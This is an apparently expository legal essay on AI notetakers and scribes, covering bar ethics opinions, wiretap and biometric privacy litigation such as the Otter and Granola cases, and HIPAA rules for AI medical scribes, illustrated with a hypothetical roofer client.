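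Requiring permission fits the reasoning of the 2003 opinion, since an opponent or witness whom a lawyer secretly records also loses the chance to choose their words. New York's bar associations have long held this view. In the 1950s the City Bar condemned a lawyer's use of a tape recorder hidden in his office to record a conversation with opposing counsel as they went through exhibits. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 328* cites that ruling and similar ones from Colorado, Louisiana and Michigan. Texas had reached the opposite conclusion in 1953.

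Lawyers have reason to be cautious about recording even when everyone agrees to it. Under *Upjohn* and *Warner*, a word-for-word transcript of a witness interview probably gets less protection than a lawyer's own notes. The roofer's payroll clerk might happily let the roofer's lawyer record an interview, but the roofer would be the one to suffer if the foreman's lawyer obtained the transcript.

### Guidance in other places

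New York's guidance on AI recording is unusually detailed, and the New York State Bar Association now also has its own. On 31 October 2026 its House of Delegates approved the *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which include one guideline on recording, transcribing and summarising conversations and another on AI agents. Two months earlier, in the State Bar advice column *Attorney Professionalism Forum*, Syracuse, Goldrich and colleagues (2026) had answered a lawyer whose clients were recording him.

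Elsewhere, lawyers have had to rely on less formal advice. In Illinois, 2Civility, a website on lawyers' professionalism, says Opinion 2025-6 doesn't bind its readers but closely matches their own duties. *AI Recording and Transcribing Tools* (2026), a Wisconsin Lawyer column by the State Bar of Wisconsin's ethics counsel, Timothy Pierce, advises lawyers to understand the technology, get the client's consent, protect confidentiality and verify the results. The column isn't a formal opinion. Florida's and Texas's opinions on generative AI deal mainly with its general use in legal work.

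| Guidance | Client's consent | Checks on the provider | Client's own recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 498 (2021) | Advisable before recording | Terms of service and security | No specific advice |
| ABA Opinion 512 (2024) | Informed consent for self-learning tools, and perhaps for others | Security, retention, rights over data, notice of breaches and legal demands | No specific advice |
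| New York City Opinion 2025-6 (2025) | Necessary for every AI recording | Storage, training, deletion and exposure to discovery | Ask the client not to use it, warn of the risks, disclaim unreviewed summaries |
| Syracuse and colleagues, State Bar column (2026) | Necessary when the lawyer records | Lawyer and client can agree on a product and its settings | Ban it or set conditions in the engagement letter |
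| 2Civility (Illinois) | Recommended | Recommended | Covered, drawing on New York City's opinion |

The ABA issued its opinions before AI notetakers became an everyday problem for lawyers, which probably explains the gaps in the last column. All five sources agree on consent to some degree, but they differ more on what a lawyer should do about someone else's recorder.

### Do AI recorders need special treatment?

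Nicole Black, who writes about legal technology for *The Daily Record*, thinks AI recorders didn't need most of the guidance in Opinion 2025-6. The North Carolina Bar Association (2026) quotes her objection in its article on AI recording tools. She does praise the part about clients who bring their own tools, and she appreciates the City Bar's willingness to give early guidance on new technology.

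Other commentators also found little new in the opinion, though this bothered them less. MyShingle calls consent and secure storage "rather obvious caveats". The Law for Lawyers Today's *Is Your AI Meeting Assistant an Ethics Violation Waiting to Happen* (2026) summarises the opinion under the heading "New Technology, Same Ethics Rules" and treats it as a practical roadmap.

The committee's reasoning partly supports Black. It took its conclusion on consent almost entirely from the 2003 opinion on taping, and it acknowledged in a footnote that AI transcription doesn't significantly change the analysis. Lawyers already had to protect recordings, check notes and supervise staff. If a committee writes a separate opinion for each new product, lawyers may come to think that no rules apply to a product until an opinion mentions it.

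Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Ethical Ramifications of Using AI in Attorney Client Conversations* defends treating AI differently from older recording machines, arguing that AI draws inferences from what people say while the older machines only captured it. Suppose the roofer's lawyer wonders aloud whether the foreman counted as a manager and so wasn't entitled to overtime, then drops the idea a minute later. A tape would preserve both remarks, but an AI summary might list "argue that the foreman was a manager" as an action item.

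That difference is real, but a junior associate can make the same mistake, and the committee told lawyers to review notes written by people too. The provider's role seems more important, since a tape recorder's manufacturer never received the tape. Even this isn't entirely new, because lawyers have stored files with cloud companies for years under similar ethical advice. So Black is mostly right that the old rules already cover AI notetakers. But many lawyers wouldn't have realized that Zoom's or Teams's default settings could put them in breach of a rule about tape recorders, so a short opinion on this is useful.

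Another City Bar committee wants to go much further than Black. In August 2026 it called for a national framework on AI within the ABA's model rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. A common rule would help lawyers whose clients live in several states, but it could go out of date quickly. The ABA's committee warned in Opinion 512 that changes in the technology might alter its conclusion on informed consent, and an advisory opinion is much easier to replace than a rule that dozens of states have adopted.

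### When the client brings the recorder

The part of Opinion 2025-6 that Black praises concerns the roofer's situation. The committee said that lawyers who know a client is recording should warn her about the disadvantages. The roofer's lawyer didn't know, and the opinion doesn't require him to search for a hidden notetaker. But the committee also expected lawyers to understand the tools their clients use, so he would have a better defence if he had asked whether she was recording.

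The committee thought that, ideally, clients would agree in advance not to use their own AI recorders without telling the lawyer. If a client insists on using one, the lawyer can ask her not to record a particular conversation and warn her that she may lose confidentiality and privilege. He can also add a term to the engagement letter that her AI summaries don't bind him unless she promptly lets him check them, though they would have to negotiate who pays for the checking. The committee conceded that none of these options is a complete solution. The engagement letter term mainly protects the lawyer, by stopping a client from holding him to advice that the software garbled, and doesn't keep the transcript away from the foreman.

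Syracuse and colleagues argue that a lawyer's duty goes further. New York's official comment on Rule 1.6 tells lawyers to guard against careless disclosure by people "participating in the representation of the client". They reason that a client participates in her own case, so her lawyer must take reasonable steps to stop her from giving up privilege by accident. This reads the comment too broadly, since it most naturally refers to people who help the lawyer, and a client is free to reveal her own secrets. The duty to explain supports their argument better, because a client can't make an informed decision about recording if nobody has told her what she might lose. Even so, they say an early conversation about AI recording is best practice but not strictly required.

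They also offer a clause for engagement letters that bars the lawyer and the client from recording each other with AI without advance consent. The New York State Bar's Opinion 1270 allows lawyers to ban recording by the client outright, if the letter doesn't mislead the client about when the lawyer may stop representing her and doesn't treat her signature as irrevocable consent to his withdrawal if she breaks the ban. In practice the ban works mostly as a warning. If the roofer broke it, her lawyer might be entitled to drop her as a client, but that wouldn't remove the transcript from the provider's servers.

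A warning in an engagement letter may also come too late. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) reports that more clients are turning to AI for legal guidance before they hire a lawyer. The warning would not reach an accountant or business partner who joins a call with a bot either, since neither signs the letter.

MyShingle proposes that lawyers make the recording themselves and share the transcript, so that clients have no reason to run their own software. The lawyer can then choose a provider whose contract forbids training on the recording, and the client gets the reminder of the advice that she probably wanted. But she also gets a full transcript that she can forward to a friend or paste into a chatbot. A short written summary checked by the lawyer would meet most clients' needs with less risk. Neither approach would have helped the roofer, who never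 meant to record her lawyer.

Personal AI agents let clients do more that their lawyers can't control. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed Florida opinion under which AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Florida can hold its lawyers to such limits, but it has no similar authority over a client whose agent reads her email, including everything her lawyer has sent her. Her lawyer can only ask what software has access to her inbox and explain why it matters, preferably before he first writes to her.

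## When is an AI listener an illegal wiretap?

Bar associations can discipline the roofer's lawyer, but they have no authority over the roofer or the company that runs her notetaker. Wiretap laws apply to both. In an all-party-consent state, those laws may also give the lawyer a claim. If he sues the company, the outcome will depend largely on whether the court sees it as a tool the roofer was using or as an eavesdropper she let onto the call.

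### What the federal Wiretap Act forbids

The Wiretap Act makes it illegal to intentionally intercept a call, an electronic message or a private spoken conversation. Intercepting means using a device to acquire the contents. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that the contents must be acquired during transmission. A notetaker that transcribes a live call fits this definition. A personal agent that reads last year's letters from a lawyer probably doesn't, although other laws protect stored messages.

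Smart-speaker companies can argue that a recording caused by an accidental activation isn't intentional. In *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation* (2020), a federal judge in California dismissed some claims over Google's recordings and let others go ahead. Google later settled.

The Act allows a recording if one participant consents. The defendant must prove actual consent, as a federal court restated in *Calhoun v. Google* (2026), a case about Chrome browser data. The roofer set her notetaker to start automatically, so its provider can say that she agreed to the recording even though she forgot about it. But she may not have agreed to everything the provider did afterwards. The original complaint against Otter, *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, alleges that the company didn't tell even its own customers that it trained its models on their conversations.

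The supervisor who hid a pendant in the roofer's office has no such defence if he wasn't part of the conversation, because nobody in it had agreed to the recording.

Consent also fails if the person intercepts the conversation to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as fraud). The usual example is someone who records a call to blackmail the other speaker. This limit matters in notetaker cases because the customer's consent would otherwise normally defeat the federal claim. The Otter plaintiffs rely on it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*.

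So does the plaintiff in *Chamberlain v. Granola*. According to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026), she argues that Granola's alleged violations of California privacy law cancel the consent of the customer who turned the software on. Taken literally, her argument would make every recording that breaks a state's all-party consent rule a federal offence too, and the federal one-party consent rule would have no effect in those states. The Ninth Circuit has avoided that result by asking what the recording was for, not whether making it broke another law. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* treats this approach as a hurdle for the plaintiff.

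In May 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles dismissed a Wiretap Act claim over website tracking because the plaintiff had not described an independent criminal or tortious purpose, according to Mealey's *Privacy Tester's Data-Sharing Suit Partially Dismissed By California Federal Judge* (2026). Plaintiffs have a better argument when they point to something the company planned to do later, such as using the recordings in a way that itself invades privacy. Companies reply that they only wanted to make money, and judges have disagreed about whether that is enough.

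The Act also exempts communications companies acting in the ordinary course of their business. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, decided in January 2026, a federal court applied this exemption to an AI tool that analysed phone calls to dental offices. The blog Inside Class Actions reports that the court treated the analysis as part of the phone service, and the use of call data to improve the AI as "at minimum incidental" to providing that service. This reasoning suits a phone or video platform that adds its own transcription, but it suits a separate notetaker less well, because a different service already connects the people on the call.

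### How many states require everyone's consent?

Federal law sets a minimum, and states can be stricter. Texas, New York and the District of Columbia follow the one-party rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*. By one common count, 11 states are stricter: California, Delaware, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, Nevada, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. In a journal article, Anderson, Sinha, Cohen and Jones count 16 states with all-party or mixed rules.

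The counts differ because several states don't fit either category:

- Oregon lets one participant record a phone call, but generally requires that everyone in a face-to-face conversation know about the recorder.
- Nevada does the reverse. Its supreme court has read the state's statute to require everyone's consent for phone calls, while one participant may record a conversation in person.
- Connecticut follows the one-party rule in its criminal law but lets people sue over phone calls recorded without everyone's consent.
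- Michigan's statute appears to require everyone's consent, but a state appeals court held in 1982 that participants may record their own conversations.

The count of states that consistently require everyone's consent is therefore smaller than the count of states where someone recording with only one party's consent could face legal trouble. The second count is more useful to a lawyer deciding whether to allow a notetaker.

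A call can also cross state lines. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's rule to a brokerage whose Georgia office recorded calls with California clients. Someone who records calls with people in several states is safest following the strictest rule that might apply.

Most of the important rulings on AI listeners come from California, but plaintiffs have begun to use other states' laws. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that by early November 2026 a patient had filed a class action in Pittsburgh under Pennsylvania's wiretap law over the use of AI in medical visits. Patients had already filed similar lawsuits against the California health systems Sharp and Sutter.

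### Three sections of the California Penal Code

The California Invasion of Privacy Act, usually called CIPA, dates from 1967. Three of its sections matter most for AI listeners.

**Section 631** covers wiretapping. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California divided it into four clauses. The first forbids tapping a line. The second forbids reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without everyone's consent, and the third forbids using information obtained that way. The fourth forbids helping someone do any of these things.

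A participant doesn't break section 631 by listening to or taping her own conversation. A California appeals court held this in *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), where a man had attached a tape recorder to his phone. The court reasoned that nobody is surprised that the other person on a call is listening. The state supreme court reached a different result in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), where a woman had someone else listen in on a call with her former husband. That court was concerned about an "unannounced second auditor", whether a person or a machine.

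**Section 632** forbids recording or eavesdropping on a confidential communication without everyone's consent. Unlike section 631, it applies to participants in the conversation. If the roofer and her lawyer are in California, he could use section 632 against her for recording him without his consent.

Under section 632, a call can be confidential even if its content is mundane, as long as someone on it could reasonably expect that nobody was overhearing or recording it. In *Taylor*, Judge Illston allowed a section 632 claim over a pizza order, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025).

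**Section 632.7** forbids recording certain calls on mobile and cordless phones without everyone's consent. The conversation doesn't have to be confidential, so a plaintiff has less to prove. But this section may not help someone who joined a video meeting from a laptop.

### A tape recorder or an eavesdropper?

A notetaker's provider may have broken section 631 if it is like the person listening in *Ribas*, but not if it is like the tape recorder in *Rogers*. The roofer could also be liable under the fourth clause for helping the provider to eavesdrop.

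Federal judges in California have mostly used two tests. Under the **extension test**, the provider counts as part of the customer if it only captures and stores data for the customer's use. In the leading example, *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the software company FullStory recorded visitors' keystrokes and clicks on a diet company's website. The judge compared FullStory's product to a tape recorder because nobody had alleged that FullStory used the data for itself.

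Under the **capability test**, the provider is a third party if it could use the communications for its own purposes, even if it never does. The judge who adopted this test in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) relied on the structure of section 631, whose second clause forbids learning what someone said and whose third forbids using it. If a plaintiff had to prove use under the second clause, the third would be redundant. The judge also noted that the court in *Ribas* had not asked what the listener intended to do with the information.

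In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, people who had phoned companies' customer-service lines sued over Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, which supplies businesses with a virtual agent and assists their human agents. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the first complaint in 2024 under an exemption in section 631. But in February 2025 it let an amended complaint proceed, holding that an AI product with the "capability" to use callers' data for its maker's benefit can be a third party, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025).

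Google's defence is now that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon told callers that outside companies help to record their calls, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). Google filed its last brief on the point in September 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed. If the argument succeeds, a clear announcement could protect a provider even under the capability test.

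Six months after *Ambriz*, Judge Illston adopted the capability test in a case about a call to a pizza restaurant. Eliza Taylor had phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, and given her name, address and credit card number to what she thought was Domino's own system, but ConverseNow's AI assistant had answered. ConverseNow's website said that the company handled millions of calls a month and that its "self-learning system evolves even faster every day" as a result. This claim that it learned from customers' calls would also have counted as evidence under the extension test.

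A third ruling extended the capability test to another part of the state. On 17 November 2025 the federal court in San Diego refused to dismiss *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case against a company that sells call-analysis software. The law firm Holland & Knight calls this a "mere capability" approach and contrasts it with *Lisota*, although *Lisota* depended on an exemption in the federal Act.

The capability test protects people who can't find out what a provider does with their words. But it is hard to apply, because almost any company that holds a readable transcript is technically capable of using it. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the "Technological Capability" to Violate California's Privacy Laws* emphasises the technical side of *Ambriz*. A contract that forbids training won't protect the provider if judges look only at technology, but it might if they also consider what the contract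 allows. Some earlier plaintiffs lost even under the capability test because they hadn't explained how the provider could use their chats for anything except serving its customer.

A contract that bars training and sharing may therefore do more to support the roofer's claim of privilege than to protect the provider if her lawyer sues it under section 631. Asking everyone on the call for permission is a more reliable defence.

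### The Otter litigation

*In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation* is the most important notetaker case so far. It combines four class actions filed in August and September 2025 in the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs say that Otter's notetaker recorded meetings without everyone's consent and that the company used the conversations to train its models.

Otter's two main arguments for dismissal were that it wasn't a third party, because it provided a service at the direction of the account holder or meeting host, and that the plaintiffs hadn't suffered a concrete injury. At a hearing on 3 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee said she was "not persuaded" by the second argument, according to *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation* (Miller, 2026).

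Later that month, she allowed the federal wiretap claim, the main California privacy claims and the Illinois voice-data claim to proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Lee accepted that recording, transcribing and keeping private conversations without consent could be an injury in itself. She dismissed several narrower privacy claims and the claims that Otter had accessed the plaintiffs' computers without authorisation, but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that several plaintiffs failed to show that they had reasonably expected privacy.

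Plaintiffs who say a conversation was confidential must give some detail about its substance. Clifford Chance reports that calling it "private" or "sensitive" was not enough. This requirement is somewhat at odds with the ordinary meaning of section 632, under which confidentiality depends on whether people expected a recording. But the subject of a conversation can be good evidence of what they expected.

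The requirement is harder for people whose conversations were professionally confidential, because they have to describe in a public court filing what they wanted to keep private. A client can probably say that she discussed a threatened wage claim with her lawyer without giving up privilege over what they said about it. If her lawyer is the one suing, he should get her consent before describing the call at all, because his duty of confidentiality covers almost everything about her case.

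The court in Lee was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it did not decide whether Otter had wiretapped anyone. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a plausible claim. Clifford Chance's summary is misleading because it says that a court "found" that Otter had acted as a third-party eavesdropper. Baird Holm more accurately says that the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter used conversations for its own commercial purposes, so they can go on arguing that it was an eavesdropper. Otter can still produce evidence that people consented or that it handled their data differently from what the plaintiffs allege.

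Companies that lose at this first stage sometimes win after the court reviews the evidence. In mid-2026, a federal judge in California ruled for Papa John's and its call-centre contractor, Cognizant, without a trial. California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026) says the decision might affect later wiretap cases.

### Does a visible bot make a difference?

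Otter's notetaker usually appears in the list of participants, so the company can argue that people who saw it and stayed on the call consented to the recording. Granola can't easily make that argument because it adds no bot to the meeting.

The plaintiff in *Chamberlain v. Granola* filed her class action in the same federal court in July 2026. She says that people can't consent to software they don't know is there, and that Granola's notices don't solve the problem because customers have to turn them on. Bleicher and Landis point out that people without Granola accounts also can't opt out of training. Even when customers do opt out, Granola warns that it "cannot guarantee that anonymized data wasn't used" before the change, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

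Granola can argue, as Otter cannot, that its customer starts the app each time on her own computer, which is more like the man in *Rogers* switching on his tape recorder. The comparison is weaker once the audio reaches Granola's servers, and it wouldn't help the customer under section 632, because that section applies to participants who record. If the court accepts the plaintiff's theory of consent, hiding the notetaker to make meetings less awkward will prove costly.

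A notice can also leave out too much. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, filed in a California state court, a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard that her call "will be recorded". She argues that the notice didn't disclose that a separate AI company was receiving her words and using them to improve its products. A lawyer who announces "I'm recording this" on a client call could face a similar objection if the notetaker's provider trains on the transcript.

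*Thele v. Google* failed at an earlier step. The plaintiffs said that Google had turned on Gemini's features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default, which gave it access to their private messages. On 7 July 2026 Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case because they lacked standing, the requirement that someone suing in federal court show a concrete injury. They had listed sensitive information that Gemini "could have" reached, but in a passage quoted by Vivian Wen, a New York litigator, Wise wrote that they had not identified "what – if any – personal data Gemini actually accessed or used". They also couldn't get an injunction, because they could turn the features off. They have since amended their complaint.

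This is consistent with the capability test, under which the possibility of misuse is enough. In *Taylor*, nobody doubted that ConverseNow had received the caller's words, and the question was what else it could do with them. The *Thele* plaintiffs, however, hadn't shown that Gemini had taken in any of theirs. People suing over personal agents may often have this difficulty, because an agent with access to an entire inbox might open only a few messages, and the senders can't tell which.

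Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid the problem by suing in state court, where standing rules can be looser. Bleicher and Landis suspect this is why Thompson made no federal claims.

### Illinois and voiceprints

Illinois gives people a separate claim if an AI listener measures their voices. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers identifiers such as fingerprints, face scans and voiceprints. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company has to explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It also has to publish a schedule for destroying the data.

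A voiceprint is a set of measurements, such as pitch and resonance, that can identify a speaker. An ordinary recording is not a voiceprint, but notetakers may create voiceprints when they label who said what. Software that separates "Speaker 1" from "Speaker 2" during one meeting may not identify anyone, but if it recognises the roofer's lawyer when he joins her next call, it probably does.

The plaintiffs in *Walker v. Otter.ai*, now part of the combined litigation, say that Otter collected voiceprints without consent and without a published policy on keeping and destroying them, according to Law360's *Pierson Walker et al v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025). Fireflies faces similar suits in Illinois. Fireflies says that nobody uses voice data to identify speakers, which would be a good defence if the evidence supports it.

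Much may depend on that evidence, as a June 2026 ruling against Meta shows. An Illinois woman says Meta took voiceprints from her Messenger recordings. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that the judge let her case continue because the two sides still disagreed about whether Meta had obtained the recordings in a way that could identify her.

A visible bot is less useful as a defence under BIPA, which requires a written release before a company collects a voiceprint. Someone who sees a notetaker in a meeting and keeps talking may have consented to the recording, but hasn't signed that release.

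### What forty recorded calls could cost

All three laws let people recover money without proving a financial loss. In California, they can recover $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater (OpenClassActions, *Otter.ai Recording Privacy Class Action (2026 Update)*, 2026).

Suppose the roofer works in California and her notetaker secretly records 40 confidential sales calls, each with a different homeowner. If each call counts as one violation, she could owe 40 × $5,000, or $200,000. The total under California law would be the same if all 40 calls were with one customer on 40 different days.

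Damages are calculated differently under the federal Wiretap Act, which provides for $100 a day or $10,000, whichever is greater. Forty days at $100 comes to $4,000, so the regular customer would get $10,000. But the roofer's own consent would probably defeat the federal claim against her.

| Law | Consent it requires | 40 calls with 40 people | 40 calls with one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | One participant's, unless the purpose is a crime or tort | $400,000 | $10,000 |
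| CIPA (California) | Everyone's | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| BIPA (Illinois), if the software makes voiceprints | A written release from each person | $40,000 to $200,000 | $1,000 to $5,000 |

The Illinois row is for cases where the people on the calls are in Illinois and the defendant is the company that made the voiceprints. The lower figure is for negligent violations and the higher one for reckless or intentional ones. Under a 2024 amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same person's voiceprint in the same way owes that person only one award.

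A class action over 100,000 unlawfully recorded California calls would put $500 million at stake for the provider, giving it a strong reason to settle even if it expects to win. But the plaintiffs would first have to persuade a judge that their claims are similar enough to try together. Differences in consent could make that difficult, since some hosts announce the notetaker and others don't.

The roofer's lawyer, who was recorded once, might recover about $5,000 under California law. He would have to sue either his own client or the company holding the transcript of her admission, and the lawsuit would draw the foreman's attention to the recording.

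## What happens to medical confidentiality when an AI takes the notes?

Suppose the foreman's threat keeps the roofer awake. She asks her family doctor for sleeping pills, starts seeing a therapist, and tells both of them what she did to the timesheets. Both use an AI scribe. Like her lawyer, the doctor and the therapist owe her a duty of confidentiality, but her other protections differ. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, usually lets a clinic send the recordings to an outside company without asking her. And if the foreman sues for overtime under federal law, her conversations with the therapist are privileged, but those with the doctor probably aren't.

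### What clinicians gain

Clinics adopt AI scribes because writing notes takes up much of a clinician's day and often the evening. The law firm Alston & Bird cites a study in which scribes saved a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment and cut after-hours work on records by 29.3 per cent. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day might save about 50 minutes.

The best-known result concerns burnout. A sponsored article, Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent*, cites an October 2025 study of 263 physicians and advanced practice clinicians in six health systems. After 30 days with an AI scribe, the share of those in outpatient clinics who reported burnout had fallen from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent, a large drop. But the study had no comparison group, only surveys before and after clinicians started using the scribe, so it couldn't show how much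 of the change the scribe caused. Clinicians who volunteer for a new tool may expect it to help, and 30 days is too short to see whether the relief lasts.

Two randomised trials published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025 provide better evidence and found more modest benefits. At the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians started using a scribe at staggered, randomly assigned times, and their burnout scores improved. At UCLA, researchers assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. One scribe cut the time spent writing notes by nearly 10 per cent compared with the control group, while the other made no clear difference. Burnout scores improved slightly with both.

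AI scribes seem to help, though how much depends on the product. Patients may benefit too, if the doctor looks at them instead of a keyboard.

### What HIPAA lets the vendor do

HIPAA covers health insurers and clinicians who bill insurers electronically, as most do. A company that handles patient information for them, such as Abridge, whose AI scribe many large American health systems use, is a business associate. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Platform Illegally Recorded Patient-Clinician Conversations*, a clinic with a proper contract doesn't need the patient's consent under HIPAA to send Abridge a recording, because the work supports the clinic's own operations.

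The contract must state how the vendor may use the information. It must also require the vendor to protect the information, report breaches, hold subcontractors to the same limits and, where feasible, return or destroy the information when the contract ends. Federal regulators can penalise a vendor that breaks the rules. This is much stronger protection than the roofer got from the terms of her consumer notetaker.

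But the patient isn't a party to the contract and will probably never see it. HIPAA doesn't let patients sue, so if something goes wrong, she can only complain to the government or rely on another law. Even clinicians may not know the terms. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), therapists at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system that uses Abridge, say managers refused to explain the safeguards. One of them, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, has a stake in the dispute because she sits on a union bargaining committee, but her question about what happens to the recordings is reasonable. Kaiser told reporters that it keeps the recordings for no more than 14 days and doesn't use the data to train AI models.

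A vendor can generally use identifiable patient information only for the clinic's purposes and for its own administration. Lawyers disagree about whether improving the vendor's product fits within those limits. Many vendors avoid the question by asking the clinic for permission to de-identify the data, because HIPAA doesn't restrict de-identified data.

The law provides two ways to de-identify data. An expert can determine that the risk of identifying someone is very small, or the vendor can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and small geographic areas, as long as it doesn't know that what remains could still identify the patient. Voiceprints are on the list, so deleting the roofer's name from an audio file would not be enough, which makes audio harder to de-identify than a transcript.

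A case filed in Ohio may test how far this permission goes. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that a parent is suing Dayton Children's Hospital, where the parent's two children were patients, including for mental health care. The parent alleges that the hospital let Abridge use recordings to improve its products without properly telling families, and that nobody mentioned the scribe at all. The hospital "strongly" disputes the allegations. Ohio lets one participant record a conversation without the others' consent, so the parent's better arguments probably concern what happened to the recordings afterwards.

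### Do psychotherapy notes include a recording?

HIPAA gives special protection to psychotherapy notes. These are notes, in any medium, that a mental health professional makes on the content of a counselling session and keeps separate from the rest of the patient's record. They don't include session times, medication, test results or summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan and progress. A clinic generally needs the patient's written authorisation to use or disclose psychotherapy notes, even for billing or administration, but the therapist who wrote them may use them to treat the patient without it. The patient has no right under HIPAA to see them.

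This protection depends on keeping the notes separate, so an AI scribe can easily undo it. Suppose the roofer's therapist used to write "work stress, poor sleep" in the chart and keep the story of the timesheets in a private file. A scribe that drafts the progress note from the whole session may put the story in the chart. If the therapist signs the draft without removing the story, it becomes part of the ordinary record, which other clinicians treating the roofer can read, and it stays there even after the audio is deleted two weeks later.

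Adriana Webb, a Kaiser social worker, told The Markup that her patients often don't want a diagnosis such as HIV in their chart. Clinicians have always protected patients partly by choosing what to leave out. With an AI scribe, they have to find and delete sensitive details in a finished draft, at the end of a day when they were hoping to save time.

The status of the recording is less clear. A therapist who stores the audio separately could argue that it is a psychotherapy note, since it documents the content of the session. If it is, the clinic might need the patient's written authorisation before sending it to the vendor, because the treatment exception covers only the therapist's own use. A clinic that wants to rely on its business associate contract therefore has a reason to treat the audio as ordinary health information, which gives the patient less protection.

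### When no HIPAA contract covers the listener

If the roofer records the visit on her own phone or pendant, HIPAA usually doesn't apply to the recording. The law restricts clinics and their contractors, not patients or the apps they choose. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and some states protect health data held by consumer apps, but the recording is mostly subject to the terms she accepted. Her doctor hasn't breached any duty, though she may have broken a state's recording law if she didn't tell him.

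If the doctor uses a consumer notetaker without a business associate contract, HIPAA still binds the doctor, and sharing the conversation with the notetaker company violates it. But the company may not know that it holds medical records, and may treat them like notes from any other customer's meetings.

A hospital in Ontario found it hard to retrieve patient information from an unapproved tool. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, describes the incident based on what the hospital reported.

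A physician left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address, against hospital policy, for its online hepatology rounds, where doctors discuss patients with liver disease, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation. In September 2024, more than a year after leaving, he installed Otter on his own device and it gained access to his calendar. On 23 September, Otter joined the rounds and recorded them without notice.

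The doctors discussed seven patients. The transcript included names, diagnoses and treatment. The staff discovered the recording only when Otter emailed a summary and a link to the transcript after the meeting.

The hospital then tried to get the information back. Of the 65 people on the email's recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the message or never received it. The other 12 seemed to have left the hospital. The former physician confirmed that he had removed hospital material from his accounts and devices, but he didn't respond when the hospital told him to ask Otter to delete the recording. The regulator's analyst, Denise Eades, wrote that the hospital should have made the request itself, because it was responsible for the patients' information. Thirteen months after the meeting, the hospital had no confirmation that Otter had deleted anything.

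The hospital also blocked Otter and similar tools on its own network. That might stop a doctor from opening Otter at work, but probably not a bot that joins from outside through an invitation link, as this one did. Eades's recommendation of a meeting "lobby", where the host must approve each participant, addresses that route more directly, but it still depends on a busy host recognising the bot. The physician's privacy training, in 2021 and 2022, had not covered AI tools.

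Ontario's commissioner has since published guidance on AI scribes for developers and health organisations, according to IAPP's *Canada's provincial DPAs discuss approach to medical AI scribe guidance*. But the incident involved a tool that no one at the hospital had chosen, so better purchasing rules alone would not have prevented it.

### The therapist's privilege and the doctor's

The federal privilege for therapy comes from *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, had shot and killed Ricky Allen. She then had about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker. Allen's family sued Redmond and asked for Beyer's notes. When Redmond and Beyer refused to hand them over, the trial judge told the jurors they could presume the notes would have hurt Redmond's case. The jury awarded the family $545,000.

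The Supreme Court held that the conversations and the notes were privileged. It reasoned that therapy depends on trust, and that even the possibility of disclosure could make patients hold back. The appeals court had favoured a balancing test, with a judge weighing the patient's privacy against the need for the evidence in each case. The justices rejected that test because a patient can't rely on a promise of confidentiality that a judge may later revoke. They left room for exceptions, such as when a therapist can prevent serious harm only by disclosing what a patient said.

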